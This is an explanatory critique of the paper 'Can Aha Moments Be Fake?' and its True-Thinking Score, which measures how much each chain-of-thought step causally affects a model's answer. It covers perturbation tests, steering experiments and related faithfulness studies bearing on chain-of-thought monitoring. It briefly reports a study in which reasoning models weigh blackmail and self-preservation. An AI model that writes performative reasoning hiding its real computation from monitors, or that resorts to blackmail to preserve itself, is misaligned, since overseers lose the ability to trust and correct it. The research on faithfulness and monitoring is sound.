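# "Can Aha Moments Be Fake?": measuring which chain-of-thought steps affect a model's answer

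## How the paper scores a single reasoning step

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how much one sentence of a language model's written reasoning affects the model's final answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* to separate the sentences a model uses from those that only look useful.

The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it gives its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first, which helps a lot on mathematics and programming. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made one behavior of these models famous in its paper on the model R1. Partway through an algebra problem, an experimental version of R1 wrote "Wait, wait", said it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. "Aha moment" now refers to any self-verification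 step, in which a model appears to check or reconsider its work.

Many people read chains of thought to learn how a model reached its answer, and safety researchers hope to spot bad intentions in them. Both uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Earlier researchers tested faithfulness by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the chain mentioned it, by injecting an error into the chain, or by stopping the chain early and making the model answer. These tests mostly yield one result per chain, such as whether the hint was mentioned or whether the answer changed. A single result can't show that, for example, only ten of a chain's hundred sentences affected the answer.

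Jiachen Zhao and Weiyan Shi are at Northeastern University, and Yiyou Sun and Dawn Song are at the University of California, Berkeley. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Zhao, Sun and colleagues thank MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, for its support. They posted the paper on 28 October 2025 and revised it on 30 January 2026. A third version, under a new title, was circulating by late May 2026. It covers eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas the earlier versions concentrated on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

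### Four readings of the model's confidence

Zhao and colleagues start with a question and the chain of thought that a model has written for it. They split the chain into sentences and treat each sentence as a step. They also record the answer the model gives after the full chain and use it as the reference answer. It need not be correct, because the score concerns how a step affects the model's own answer.

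To score a step, "Can Aha Moments Be Fake?" cuts the chain of thought right after it and adds the cue "The final result is", which makes the model answer immediately. Researchers call this early-exit answering. The score depends on the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the reference answer at that point.

"Can Aha Moments Be Fake?" measures the model's confidence in its answer under four conditions, with the step either intact or perturbed and the steps before it, called the context, either intact or perturbed. A step is perturbed by adding a small, nonzero random offset between -3 and 3 to its numbers. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines to recomputing the score on other models, gives an example from a counting problem, where (33 + 19 + 14) - (6 + 4 + 2) + 0 becomes (30 + 16 + 17) - (5 + 2 + 0) + -2. The wording, length and logic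 of the sentence hardly change, so any change in confidence should come from the different numbers and not from the text looking odd.

Many sentences in a chain contain no numbers. When scoring one of these, Zhao and colleagues delete the whole sentence. In the context, they change only numbers, so sentences without numbers stay as the model wrote them.

Thinking Machines notes that the paper does not fully specify how to compute the confidence. Thinking Machines' own code uses the joint probability of all the tokens (word fragments) in the answer. The guide also ends the model's reasoning before asking for the answer, whereas the paper puts its cue inside the reasoning. Thinking Machines expects such choices to shift the baseline but leave the scores mostly unchanged. That is plausible when confidence is near the middle of the scale, but doubtful when the baseline is close to 0 or 1, because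 there is little room for any difference to show.

Scoring each step takes four readings, so a chain of 100 sentences needs 400. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a lot of computation and do not propose the score as a real-time detector.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Write S for the confidence in the reference answer, with 1 for intact and 0 for perturbed. The subscript describes the step and the number in brackets describes the context, so S₀(1) is the model's confidence when the step is perturbed and everything before it is intact. The score combines two differences:

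Necessity test: S₁(1) − S₀(1)

Sufficiency test: S₁(0) − S₀(0)

TTS = ½ × ( |S₁(1) − S₀(1)| + |S₁(0) − S₀(0)| )

Each difference is a version of the average treatment effect in statistics, the outcome with a treatment minus the outcome without it. Here the treatment is leaving the step as the model wrote it.

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, which is positive when the step pushed the model towards its eventual answer and negative when it pushed the model away. Zhao and colleagues explain that they want to measure how much a step matters to the computation, in either direction. Without the bars, a step with +0.4 on one test and -0.4 on the other would average to zero and appear decorative, although it had a large effect both times. A high score does not show that a step is good reasoning, because "true-thinking" covers any step that causally affects the answer, including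 a mistake that leads the model astray.

The second test is needed because the first can miss steps that the model uses. If changing a step has no effect on the answer, the model may have ignored that step, or it may have used it but had enough support for the same answer from other steps.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a step can matter. In the AND case, the answer depends on the step and the context together, as in a count where every item has to be right. Corrupting the step changes the answer, so the necessity test detects the step's effect. In the OR case, either the step or the context is enough alone. The typical example is a successful check of earlier work. If the check is corrupted, the model can still get the answer from the earlier work, so the necessity test detects no effect. The sufficiency test therefore corrupts the context. If the model then keeps its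 answer when the check is intact but not when the check is also corrupted, it was using the check. According to the paper, earlier step-by-step tests that relied on necessity alone would have classified such checks as unfaithful reasoning.

"Sufficiency" has a looser meaning here than in logic. A step that raises confidence from 0.10 to 0.30 under a corrupted context scores 0.20 for sufficiency, even though it is not enough to secure the answer.

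### Three invented examples

The following cases use made-up confidences for illustration. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and 6 are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.

In an example of an **AND step**, the context has established the 33 and the 19, and the step gives 6 as the number of multiples of both. When all three numbers are correct, the model's confidence in the answer 46 is 0.90. Changing the 6 to 8 lowers it to 0.20. If the 33 and the 19 are wrong, confidence is only 0.05 even with the correct 6, and 0.03 with the 8.

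In this example of an **OR step**, the context has already reached 46, and the step checks that result: "Wait, 27 are multiples of 3 only, 13 of 5 only and 6 of both, and 27 + 13 + 6 = 46." Corrupting the check barely matters when the context is intact (0.95 against 0.94), but it matters a lot when the context is corrupted (0.70 with the check intact, 0.10 with it corrupted).

In an example of a decorative step, the text is the same check, word for word, but the model does not use it. The model's confidence is 0.950 or 0.949 when the context is sound and 0.040 or 0.038 when the context is corrupted.

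| Step | Both intact | Step perturbed | Context perturbed | Both perturbed | Necessity | Sufficiency | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| OR | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 |
| Decorative | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |

The OR check and the decorative check would look identical to a reader, and nearly identical to an experimenter who ran only the necessity test (0.01 against 0.001). Only the readings with a corrupted context distinguish them.

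The AND step scores only 0.36, even though changing one number cut the model's chance of giving its original answer from near-certainty to one in five. The score is low because it averages two test results, neither of which can exceed 1. A step that passes only one test therefore cannot score above 0.5, however strong its effect. To score above 0.7, a step needs two results that add up to more than 1.4, so each must exceed 0.4.

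The steps that could score at least 0.7 are probably sentences that announce the result, such as "So the answer is 46." A false announcement can mislead the model even when the earlier steps are sound, and a true one can lead it to the right answer even when they are corrupted. Intermediate calculations will rarely have both effects. The abstract of the paper's January 2026 version leads with the share of steps that score at least 0.7, but this is not the proportion of steps that matter. The cut-off for decorative steps is also strict. Most of the paper's counts of them use a TTS of 0.005 or less, which means that the two changes in confidence add up to no more than one percentage point.

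### Where the definition can mislead

Zhao and colleagues call their framework "inherently approximate" in both early versions of the paper. They say it may not capture every causal pathway and describe the score as a probe rather than "a definitive oracle of internal reasoning".

The procedure cuts the chain of thought directly after the step, so the score measures only how the step affects an answer given at that point. Much of a sentence's effect comes through the sentences that follow it. "Let me count the multiples of 3 and 5 separately" determines the whole method, yet a model that has to answer immediately afterward may be no better able to give the result than it would be without the sentence. Similarly, "Wait, let me check that" affects the answer, if at all, by leading to a check, and the procedure cuts the chain before the check begins.

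How an experimenter divides the text therefore affects the scores. Thinking Machines splits chains at words such as "So" and "Wait", and reports that the resulting fragments, like "Wait, let me re-check.", can score as decorative even when the recalculation around them does not. The guide suggests that the paper's sentence-by-sentence division keeps the cue and the recalculation together. But this works only when both are in the same sentence, since a full stop after "re-check" isolates the same fragment.

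Scores can also be misleading when the model's confidence is close to 0 or 1. Early in a hard problem, the model may give its eventual answer almost no probability under all four conditions. On an easy question, it may be almost certain under all four because it can solve the problem without the chain. In both cases, every step scores near zero, whatever it contributes. A small difference near 0 or 1 can also be a large relative change. If perturbing a step lowers confidence from 0.999 to 0.990 and the sufficiency test shows no difference, the chance of a different answer has risen tenfold, but the TTS is 0.0045, which is in the decorative range.

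The sufficiency test can give aha moments misleadingly low scores because it tests one correct sentence in a context where every number may be wrong. If a dozen earlier sentences support 44 and a single check supports 46, a model that answers 44 may have taken the check into account but given more weight to the rest of the chain. The check would still score low, even though the model hadn't ignored it. The problem is worse for checks that run over several sentences. The context includes everything before the step being scored, so when the experimenter scores the fourth sentence of a check, the first three are part of the corrupted material. The test therefore never measures the effect of the whole check intact.

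The score uses one scale for two different interventions, changing a number and deleting a sentence. Changing a number gives the model false information, while deleting a sentence removes information that the model may be able to recover from the surrounding text. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't use a sentence if the sentence was deleted than if its numbers were changed. This matters for aha moments because the sentences that open them often contain no numbers to change. If the context contains no numbers, the "corrupted" version is identical to the intact one, so the sufficiency test repeats the necessity test. This should seldom happen on mathematics problems, but the paper also uses CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where the chains presumably contain far fewer numbers.

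Editing a chain can also change how the model treats it, which is a problem for any method that relies on edits. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, standardised 256 chains of thought, and altered a digit at one step at a time. On average, the next result in the chain followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When the researchers let the model continue, it openly corrected the planted error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand.

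That alone might only mean that the model did not need the steps. So Kang and colleagues made the same swap inside the network, one layer at a time. For the step they examined most closely, swaps in layers 5 to 19 mostly carried through to the next result, while swaps in earlier or later layers mostly did not. They think the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then routes its computation around the bad number. If so, a step could affect the answer in an unaltered chain but stop affecting it once someone changes the step.

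If the model notices planted errors in the chains that Zhao and colleagues score, some steps may get low necessity scores even though the model was using the original steps. The sufficiency test should be less affected, because a corrupted context gives the model little correct material to check a number against. Errors are also easy to detect in three-digit addition, because the model can often do the sum without any chain. A shifted number is probably harder to notice in a competition problem, and the addition experiments don't show how large the effect would be there.

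## What the scores show across models and kinds of step

In the two early versions of the paper, most steps score close to zero and a few score very high. Zhao and colleagues scored the chains of thought of three small open models. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama (8 billion) with extra training on text generated by DeepSeek's R1, and the third was Nvidia's Nemotron (1.5 billion). All the questions were math problems, taken from the AMC and the harder AIME, which are American school competitions, and from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

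### A few high scores and many low ones

The most detailed figures are for Qwen on AIME problems from 2020 to 2024, where the mean TTS is about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3, and 2.3% score above 0.7. The distributions on the other datasets have a similar shape.

The other 97.7% of steps aren't necessarily fake, though Thinking Machines comes close to calling them that when its guide summarizes the finding as "Only ~2% of steps are truly causal." A step that passes only one of the two tests cannot score above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 excludes it even if the whole answer depends on it. The 97.7% also includes steps that score 0.2, which shift the model's confidence by a total of 40 percentage points across the two tests.

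Most steps would still fall below a lower threshold. The 2.3% of steps that score above 0.7 contribute at least 0.016 to the mean, and the 4.1% between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute at least 0.012 more. Together they account for at least 0.028 of a mean of about 0.03, so the remaining 93.6% of steps must average less than 0.01.

Some of these low scores probably belong to sentences that matter a lot to the finished chain. AIME problems are hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, and for much of the chain it may still be far from able to give its eventual answer. Even a sentence that sets up the right equation can therefore score near zero.

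High-scoring and low-scoring steps are mixed together within a chain, and later steps score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that calling a whole chain faithful or unfaithful is too coarse. The mixing also means that a reader cannot find the steps that matter by looking at only one part of the chain. The procedure itself partly causes the rise towards the end, because it cuts off the later sentences through which an early step mostly affects the answer.

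### Larger models and the choice of cutoff

The May 2026 version adds eight recent models, which Zhao and colleagues compare on MATH. This time they count only the steps at the bottom of the scale, with a TTS of 0.005 or less. These make up nearly 60% of the steps for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 ("over 30%" in the abstract), and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. These shares aren't comparable with the earlier 97.7%, which covers every step that falls short of a very strong effect, on a different dataset. The lower shares therefore don't show that newer models write far fewer useless steps.

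The larger models generally have higher average scores and fewer decorative steps than the smaller ones, such as those with 4 or 27 billion parameters. But Kimi-K2.6, with roughly a trillion parameters, has a larger share of decorative steps than Nemotron3-Super-120B, which has 120 billion.

Model size is also hard to separate from writing habits, because the models come from different companies with different training. Suppose two models need the same 40 sentences to solve a problem, but one writes 60 sentences in total and the other writes 100. Their decorative shares would be 33% and 60%, although both use the same amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B's high share could partly reflect such wordiness.

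The scores also depend on the dataset. MATH is easy for models this strong, and every step scores near zero when a model is already confident of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which measures the importance of steps differently, also supports the expectation that the chain should have less influence on easier datasets, because the reasoning is largely superfluous. The shares of low-scoring steps may therefore be higher on MATH than on problems that the same models can solve only by working through them.

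The shares depend on the choice of 0.005 as the cutoff, and an appendix to the paper gives some reason to set it higher. Zhao and colleagues used groups of steps with different scores to build steering vectors, which are fixed additions to a model's internal activations. They then tested how well each vector changed the small Nemotron's behavior. Steps that scored below 0.03 produced vectors with almost no effect, so the researchers suggest that the model treats these steps much like those that score exactly zero.

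Moving the cutoff to 0.03 could greatly change the share of steps counted as decorative. For the early Qwen model on AIME, the published figures imply that at least seven in ten steps score below 0.03, if "around 0.03" means a mean of less than 0.035. The figures don't determine how many of those steps score below 0.005, which could be almost all or very few. A decorative share of 30% or 60% is therefore only meaningful together with its cutoff. The score distributions that Zhao and colleagues describe have no natural gap that would settle where to put the cutoff.

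### How many aha moments are decorative?

Both early versions of the paper report that about 12% of Qwen's self-verification steps, or aha moments, and 21% of Nemotron's score below 0.005, the paper's threshold for decorative steps. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "many" such steps on their project page, but the other 88% of Qwen's and 79% of Nemotron's scored above the threshold. On this evidence, most aha moments have at least a little measured effect, and some have almost none.

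"At least a little" is a low threshold, since a check that scores 0.01 changes the model's confidence by only two percentage points across both tests. Some of the 79% of Nemotron's steps may score between 0.005 and 0.03, where steering vectors built from its steps barely worked.

The early versions don't report the share of all steps that score below 0.005 in the same models on the same problems. Without that share, the two percentages can't show whether aha moments differ from ordinary steps. Aha moments would be decorative much less often than ordinary steps if the share were 50%, and much more often if it were 5%.

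The May 2026 version drops both percentages and instead breaks down the eight recent models' low-scoring steps by type. Most are intermediate calculations, and some are self-verification steps. Calculations are presumably the most common kind of sentence in a mathematical chain, so they would dominate the low-scoring steps even if every type were equally likely to score low. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that calculations are more likely than self-verification steps to be decorative.

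The step types come from keyword rules, which label each step by the words in it. These rules are quick to apply and repeatable, and they work well enough for a sentence that opens with "Wait, let me check", but less well for the sentences that follow. When a model recalculates a number, the cue may be in one sentence and the arithmetic in the next, where it looks like any other calculation. Some of the low-scoring "calculations" may therefore belong to aha moments. If so, the breakdown understates how many of the decorative steps are parts of checks.

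The paper's first version labelled its examples by behavior, using categories from earlier work by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. In one example, the model has found that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8 and begins checking this another way by multiplying the percentages, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This passage scores below 0.005. It stops before the model multiplies 0.1 by 80, so the second method has not yet produced an answer to compare with the first. One would expect a low score even if the model were about to use the result of the check.

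The printed examples also show a problem with how the researchers divided the text. Several decimals contain a stray space, as in "0. 2", and one low-scoring passage about the area of a triangle breaks off at "1/2 * 3 = 1", where the model had written 1.5. The code probably treated some decimal points as full stops. If so, some scores are for fragments containing only part of a number, and a low score for such a fragment is poor evidence about the calculation it came from.

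### Two checks that scored near zero

In one of the paper's examples, which is in both the early text and the May 2026 version, the model has to find the side length of an octagon with equal sides, made by cutting the corners off a square with 10-inch sides. The answer should be to the nearest hundredth of an inch. The model calculates 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142, and gives 4.14. Then it writes "Wait, but let me compute" and repeats the last calculation with more decimals. It gets 4.1421356 and rounds this to 4.14. Every step of the check scores below 0.005.

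In the model's original chain, the check is best described as redundant, because the model already had 4.142 and further decimals could not change an answer rounded to two places. The check's low necessity score is therefore unsurprising.

In the sufficiency test, the earlier numbers are wrong but the check still contains the right answer. If the model had been certain of 4.14 independently of the chain, it would have kept that answer. But Zhao and colleagues report that, for low-scoring checks in general, corrupting the earlier steps can always turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which doesn't fit with the model already being certain. The model either ignored the check or gave more weight to everything else in the context. The second explanation is quite plausible here because the researchers scored the check one sentence at a time. When they scored the closing statement that the side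 is about 4.14, the recalculation just before it was part of the corrupted context.

The May 2026 version includes another example in its main text, a trigonometric check. Perturbing it changes the model's confidence by only 6.4 × 10⁻¹² and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it looks like a very clear case of a step that the model did not use.

The changes are too small to show whether a step matters. Almost any edit to the text shifts a network's output slightly, even if the edited sentence is irrelevant. If the model's confidence had been 0.6, changing a few numbers would have moved it by far more than a trillionth for this reason alone. Confidence this stable must be almost exactly 0 or 1, where there is no room for an effect to appear.

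If the probabilities are near 1, the model was already certain, but they may well be near 0. Programs often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and just below 1 the closest two such numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A difference of 6.4 × 10⁻¹² is too small to appear there unless the code used a more precise format, but it can appear near 0. If they are near 0, the model gave its eventual answer practically no chance under any of the four conditions. It may not have got far enough to know the answer, or the cue "The final result is" may have led it to write the answer in a different form. The measurement can't distinguish these possibilities from a check that the model ignored, so the example is much weaker evidence than it seems from the tiny numbers.

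### Claims that changed between versions

The first version of the paper concluded that only a small subset of steps are true-thinking and that most are decorative. By May 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that chains "often interleave" the two kinds and that decorative steps remain prevalent. The later wording fits the newer figures better, because decorative steps are a minority on MATH for both Kimi-K2.6 and Nemotron3-Super-120B.

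The description of the score also changed. The first version calls it a step's "faithfulness score" and describes low-scoring checks as steps that the model does not actually perform internally. The newer definition refers only to a step's causal contribution to the prediction, which is better because the experiment measures changes in an answer, not what the model computes inside. However, a caption in the May 2026 version still uses stronger language, describing the chains of recent models as "substantially performative and redundant".

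Some researchers expect models to reason more faithfully on harder problems, because there they need the written steps to reach an answer. The first version of the paper challenged this because scores on AIME are distributed much like those on easier datasets. Zhao and colleagues were right to drop that claim later, since similar distributions could come from very different uses of the chain. Scores can be near zero on easy problems because the model is already certain of the answer, and on hard ones because the answer is still out of reach.

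On 31 July 2026, the Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* brought the newer figures to a wide audience. It reported that between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. The essay attributed this range to a 2025 paper, but it comes from the paper's May 2026 version. It also left out the cutoff for counting an effect as minimal, which was 0.005.

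## Checking the score by deleting steps and by steering the model

A step's score measures how the model's confidence changed under artificial conditions, so it needs a separate check. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring steps to see whether the model could still solve the problem. They also changed the model's internal activations to see whether they could make it use or ignore a step.

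### Deleting half the chain

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in chains of thought that Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B had written for MATH problems. They removed a share of the steps, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring, and prompted the model again with the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly made it much less accurate.

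This result is consistent with the score identifying the steps that matter, but a simpler explanation is that the model copies the answer from the steps that remain. The highest-scoring steps are probably mostly sentences that state the answer, so a chain that keeps them still contains it, while deleting from the top of the ranking removes them first. Deleting every statement of the answer before comparing the two orders would separate these explanations. Deleting a random half of the steps would also help, because a repetitive chain might still lead to the same answer after losing almost any half.

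Even with those controls, the experiment couldn't rule out that the model used the deleted steps when it wrote the rest of the chain. Deleting the sentence that set out a method does no harm once the calculation is written, but the model might never have written the calculation without that sentence. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about other researchers' methods for shortening chains. They argue that a shorter chain can work just as well even if the removed steps had a causal role. Their own deletions have the same limitation.

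A model may also restore what an experimenter removes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. They cut each chain at a given sentence and let the model write 100 new continuations. The removed ideas often reappeared later. Before they accounted for this, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. If Nemotron3-Super-120B was free to reason further after reading a shortened chain, it could have restored missing steps in the same way.

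### Training a model on the shortened chains

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to write shorter chains. They took 300 chains from MATH, removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and used the rest to fine-tune Nemotron3-Nano-30B, a smaller model in the same family. They then tested it on other MATH problems and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems not used in the fine-tuning.

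"Can Aha Moments Be Fake?" compares the result with two other methods. TokenSkip uses a separate language model to remove the less important words from chains of thought, then trains a model on the shortened chains. ST-ICL trains a model on concise chains that the model itself wrote after seeing concise examples.

| Model | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
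| Before training | 88 | 732 | 76 | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84 | 686 | 76 | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79 | 496 | 79 | 324 |
| Trained on TTS-pruned chains | 88 | 488 | 87 | 279 |

The abstract, introduction and results section of the May 2026 version give the reduction in reasoning length as 66%. This is a mistake, because going from 732 tokens to 488 is a cut of one third. The 66% appears to be the share that remains. On GSM8K the cut is 20%.

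Even after the correction, the score seems to be a good guide to what a model can leave out, since ST-ICL shortened the MATH chains by almost as much but lost nine points of accuracy. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the score, because neither alternative removes whole sentences at random. The 11-point gain on GSM8K also needs another explanation, since removing useless steps should save tokens without making the model better at easy problems. Perhaps the training also taught the model to finish or format its answers more reliably.

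The result also doesn't show how the original model solved problems. A model that can learn to solve a problem without certain steps may still have relied on them before.

### Steering a model to use or disregard a step

At each layer of its network, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Zhao and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each step in chains for AMC problems. They averaged the activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored exactly 0. They call the difference the TrueThinking direction, and they calculated one for each layer:

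TrueThinking direction = mean activation (TTS ≥ 0.9) − mean activation (TTS = 0)

They steer the model by adding this direction to the activations of every token in a step, or subtracting it from them, at a single layer. They expect adding it to make the model use the step and subtracting it to make the model disregard the step.

The Engagement Test uses cases in which the model answers correctly both when a step is removed and when it is corrupted. Suppose the context supports 46, the corrupted step gives 44, and the model still answers 46. The researchers then add the steering direction to the corrupted step. If the answer becomes wrong, they conclude that the model has started to use the step.

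The Disengagement Test uses cases in which the model answers correctly from the context alone but incorrectly when the corrupted step follows it. The researchers subtract the steering direction, and if the correct answer returns, they conclude that the model has stopped using the step.

"Can Aha Moments Be Fake?" compared the TrueThinking direction with three controls. The first was a random vector of the same length. The second, attention scaling, changed how much the model drew on the step at one layer by multiplying the step's attention weights by 100 or setting them to zero. The third, DropStep, built a direction in the same way as TrueThinking but chose the steps by how much the model's confidence changed when a step was removed. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped in the Engagement Test and then in the Disengagement Test, as reported in the first version of the paper.

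| Dataset and model | TrueThinking direction | Random vector | Attention scaling | DropStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, Qwen | 55.0 / 55.7 | 4.0 / 26.9 | 6.2 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 28.6 |
| AMC, Llama | 17.6 / 35.3 | 3.5 / 20.6 | 24.8 / 20.5 | 10.5 / 32.4 |
| AMC, Nemotron | 35.7 / 54.5 | 4.5 / 45.5 | 5.1 / 27.2 | 9.0 / 45.4 |
| MATH, Qwen | 49.8 / 69.2 | 2.0 / 30.2 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 2.5 / 17.7 |
| MATH, Llama | 14.0 / 54.2 | 5.0 / 47.9 | 7.5 / 35.4 | 11.0 / 52.1 |
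| MATH, Nemotron | 59.5 / 56.3 | 21.5 / 44.6 | 21.7 / 42.7 | 6.5 / 45.1 |
| AIME, Qwen | 55.5 / 53.6 | 1.5 / 21.4 | 9.3 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 14.3 |
| AIME, Llama | 38.0 / 47.1 | 2.5 / 29.4 | 6.3 / 35.2 | 5.0 / 41.1 |
| AIME, Nemotron | 39.0 / 91.2 | 6.5 / 76.5 | 12.0 / 70.6 | 4.5 / 79.5 |

With Qwen, the direction flipped 55.0% of answers on AMC in the Engagement Test, compared with 4.0% for a random vector, and the gap was similar on the other two datasets. In the Disengagement Test, it restored at least roughly twice as many correct answers as the best control.

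Results for the other two models are more mixed. For Llama on AMC, attention scaling did better than the TrueThinking direction in the Engagement Test (24.8% against 17.6%). In the Disengagement Test on MATH, the direction restored 54.2% of Llama's correct answers, against 47.9% for a random vector and 52.1% for DropStep. All four Disengagement percentages for Llama on MATH are consistent with a sample of 48 cases. If that was the sample, the direction restored 26 answers and the random vector 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

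Zhao and colleagues' description of the effects in the Disengagement Test as "far stronger than those of random vectors" is fair only for Qwen. Thinking Machines similarly summarizes the steering results as flip rates of about 55%, against less than 30% for random vectors, but random vectors restored 45.5% of Nemotron's answers on AMC and 76.5% on AIME. The company could not repeat the steering experiment because its software does not give users access to activations.

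Random vectors probably do well in the Disengagement Test because every case starts with a wrong answer and a context that supports the right one. Any disturbance that weakens the corrupted step can lead the model to the right answer. *VERS* (2026), which steered a reasoning model's expressions of doubt, had a similar problem. At larger steering strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the researchers used a small strength to keep the comparison informative. In the Disengagement Test, how far a steering vector's flip rate exceeds the random vector's is therefore more meaningful than the flip rate itself.

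The Engagement Test has a different weakness because it counts any wrong answer. If the corrupted step points to 44 and the steered model answers 17, the steering may simply have disrupted its reasoning. The low rates for random vectors show that most disturbances of this size don't have that effect, at least in Qwen and Llama, but a direction that the model uses for some other purpose still could. A better test would count only the answers that follow from the corrupted step.

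The table also reports results at whichever layer worked best, which makes all the rates higher than they would be at a typical layer. This doesn't obviously favor the TrueThinking direction, because the same applies to the controls. For Qwen, layers 15 to 22 consistently worked best on all three datasets, so the results are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layer.

### What the direction might represent

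With a threshold as high as 0.9, the high-scoring group may consist largely of sentences that state an answer. The TrueThinking direction could then partly represent "this sentence states the conclusion", and adding it to a corrupted step could make the model take that step's wrong number as the final result. That would explain the flips even if the model has no general internal signal for whether it is thinking through a step.

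Zhao and colleagues have some evidence for their broader interpretation. In the small Nemotron, the effect of a direction grew roughly linearly with the scores of the steps used to build it, so the score seems to track a real difference in the model's activations across much of its range. But the share of steps that announce an answer may also rise with the score, so we can't tell from the trend what that difference is.

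The direction was extracted from AMC problems, but it also steered the model on MATH, AIME and CommonsenseQA. Because CommonsenseQA contains few numbers, the researchers had GPT-5 write the corrupted steps, for instance by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where to find magazines. The transfer to CommonsenseQA makes it unlikely that the direction only concerns arithmetic. However, sentences that announce an answer occur in all four datasets, so the direction could still represent such announcements. A direct test would be to build a direction from announcements and other sentences, ignoring their scores, and see whether it steers the model equally well.

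Another experiment tested whether the sufficiency test adds anything. On MATH, a direction built from necessity scores alone gave flip rates of 10.0% and 41.6%, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% for the full score. The table in the May 2026 version labels these columns only A and B, presumably for Engagement and Disengagement, and doesn't name the model. The results favor using both tests, as does the weak performance of DropStep, which leaves the context intact like the necessity test. But if the researchers used the same 0.9 threshold for both scores, fewer, more extreme steps would have passed it with the full score, and this alone could have made the direction stronger.

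### Making a model follow its own checks

The steering experiment most relevant to aha moments used correct checks that the model had not followed. In these cases, the earlier steps are corrupted and the model answers wrongly, even though the check contains enough information to reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases by adding the TrueThinking direction to the check.

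This result is better evidence than a flip in the Engagement Test, because the model has to produce one particular answer. It is also harder to attribute to random disturbance than a recovery in the Disengagement Test, because the corrupted context no longer supports the right answer. It suggests that the model had access to the information in the check and that a change at one layer could make that information determine the answer.

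The recovery doesn't show that the model had ignored the check before. If the corrupted steps had merely outweighed the check, strengthening it would have produced the same recovery. The word "fake" wouldn't fit an outweighed check, because it is still part of the model's reasoning.

The researchers also measured attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. At layer 17, adding the direction to a step increased the model's attention to it by 193%, and subtracting the direction reduced it by 32.3%. Attention is plausibly part of how the direction works, but directly scaling attention had much weaker effects in most of the tests. Either the direction also changes something else, or scaling attention at a single layer is too crude.

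An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that a broader change in attention can largely determine whether a model uses an earlier number, at least in simple addition. They altered a digit in the second partial sum of GPT-OSS-20B's additions, and the next result followed the altered digit 21.1% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered sums. Patterns from other altered sums gave only 14.7%, so replacing the model's attention did not by itself cause the increase.

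Kang and colleagues also describe a risk for steering experiments, citing earlier work showing that changing an internal representation can activate a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Steering along the TrueThinking direction may likewise make the model use a step in a way that plays little part in its normal reasoning. The results for Qwen show that researchers can control how much a written step affects the answer. To show that this direction normally determines which steps the model follows, they would need to track it in unaltered chains and find that it predicts which steps matter there. They would have to measure how much each step matters with something other than the score used to find the direction.

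## What other methods find, and what follows for monitoring

The True-Thinking Score relies on altering a model's text, and a model may respond to altered text differently from its own. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, avoided this problem by reading a model's likely answer from its activations while it reasoned. They found that the answer often appeared in the activations before it appeared in the text, especially on easy questions.

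### Reading the answer from inside the model

Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answer at many points along each chain of thought, using three methods. The first was a probe, a small classifier that used the model's activations up to that point. The second, forced answering, cut the chain there and made the model answer immediately, much like the early-exit answering used to compute the TTS. The third was a text monitor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), which read only the words and named an answer if they clearly indicated one. The researchers call the reasoning "performative" if the probe can predict the answer well before the text reveals it.

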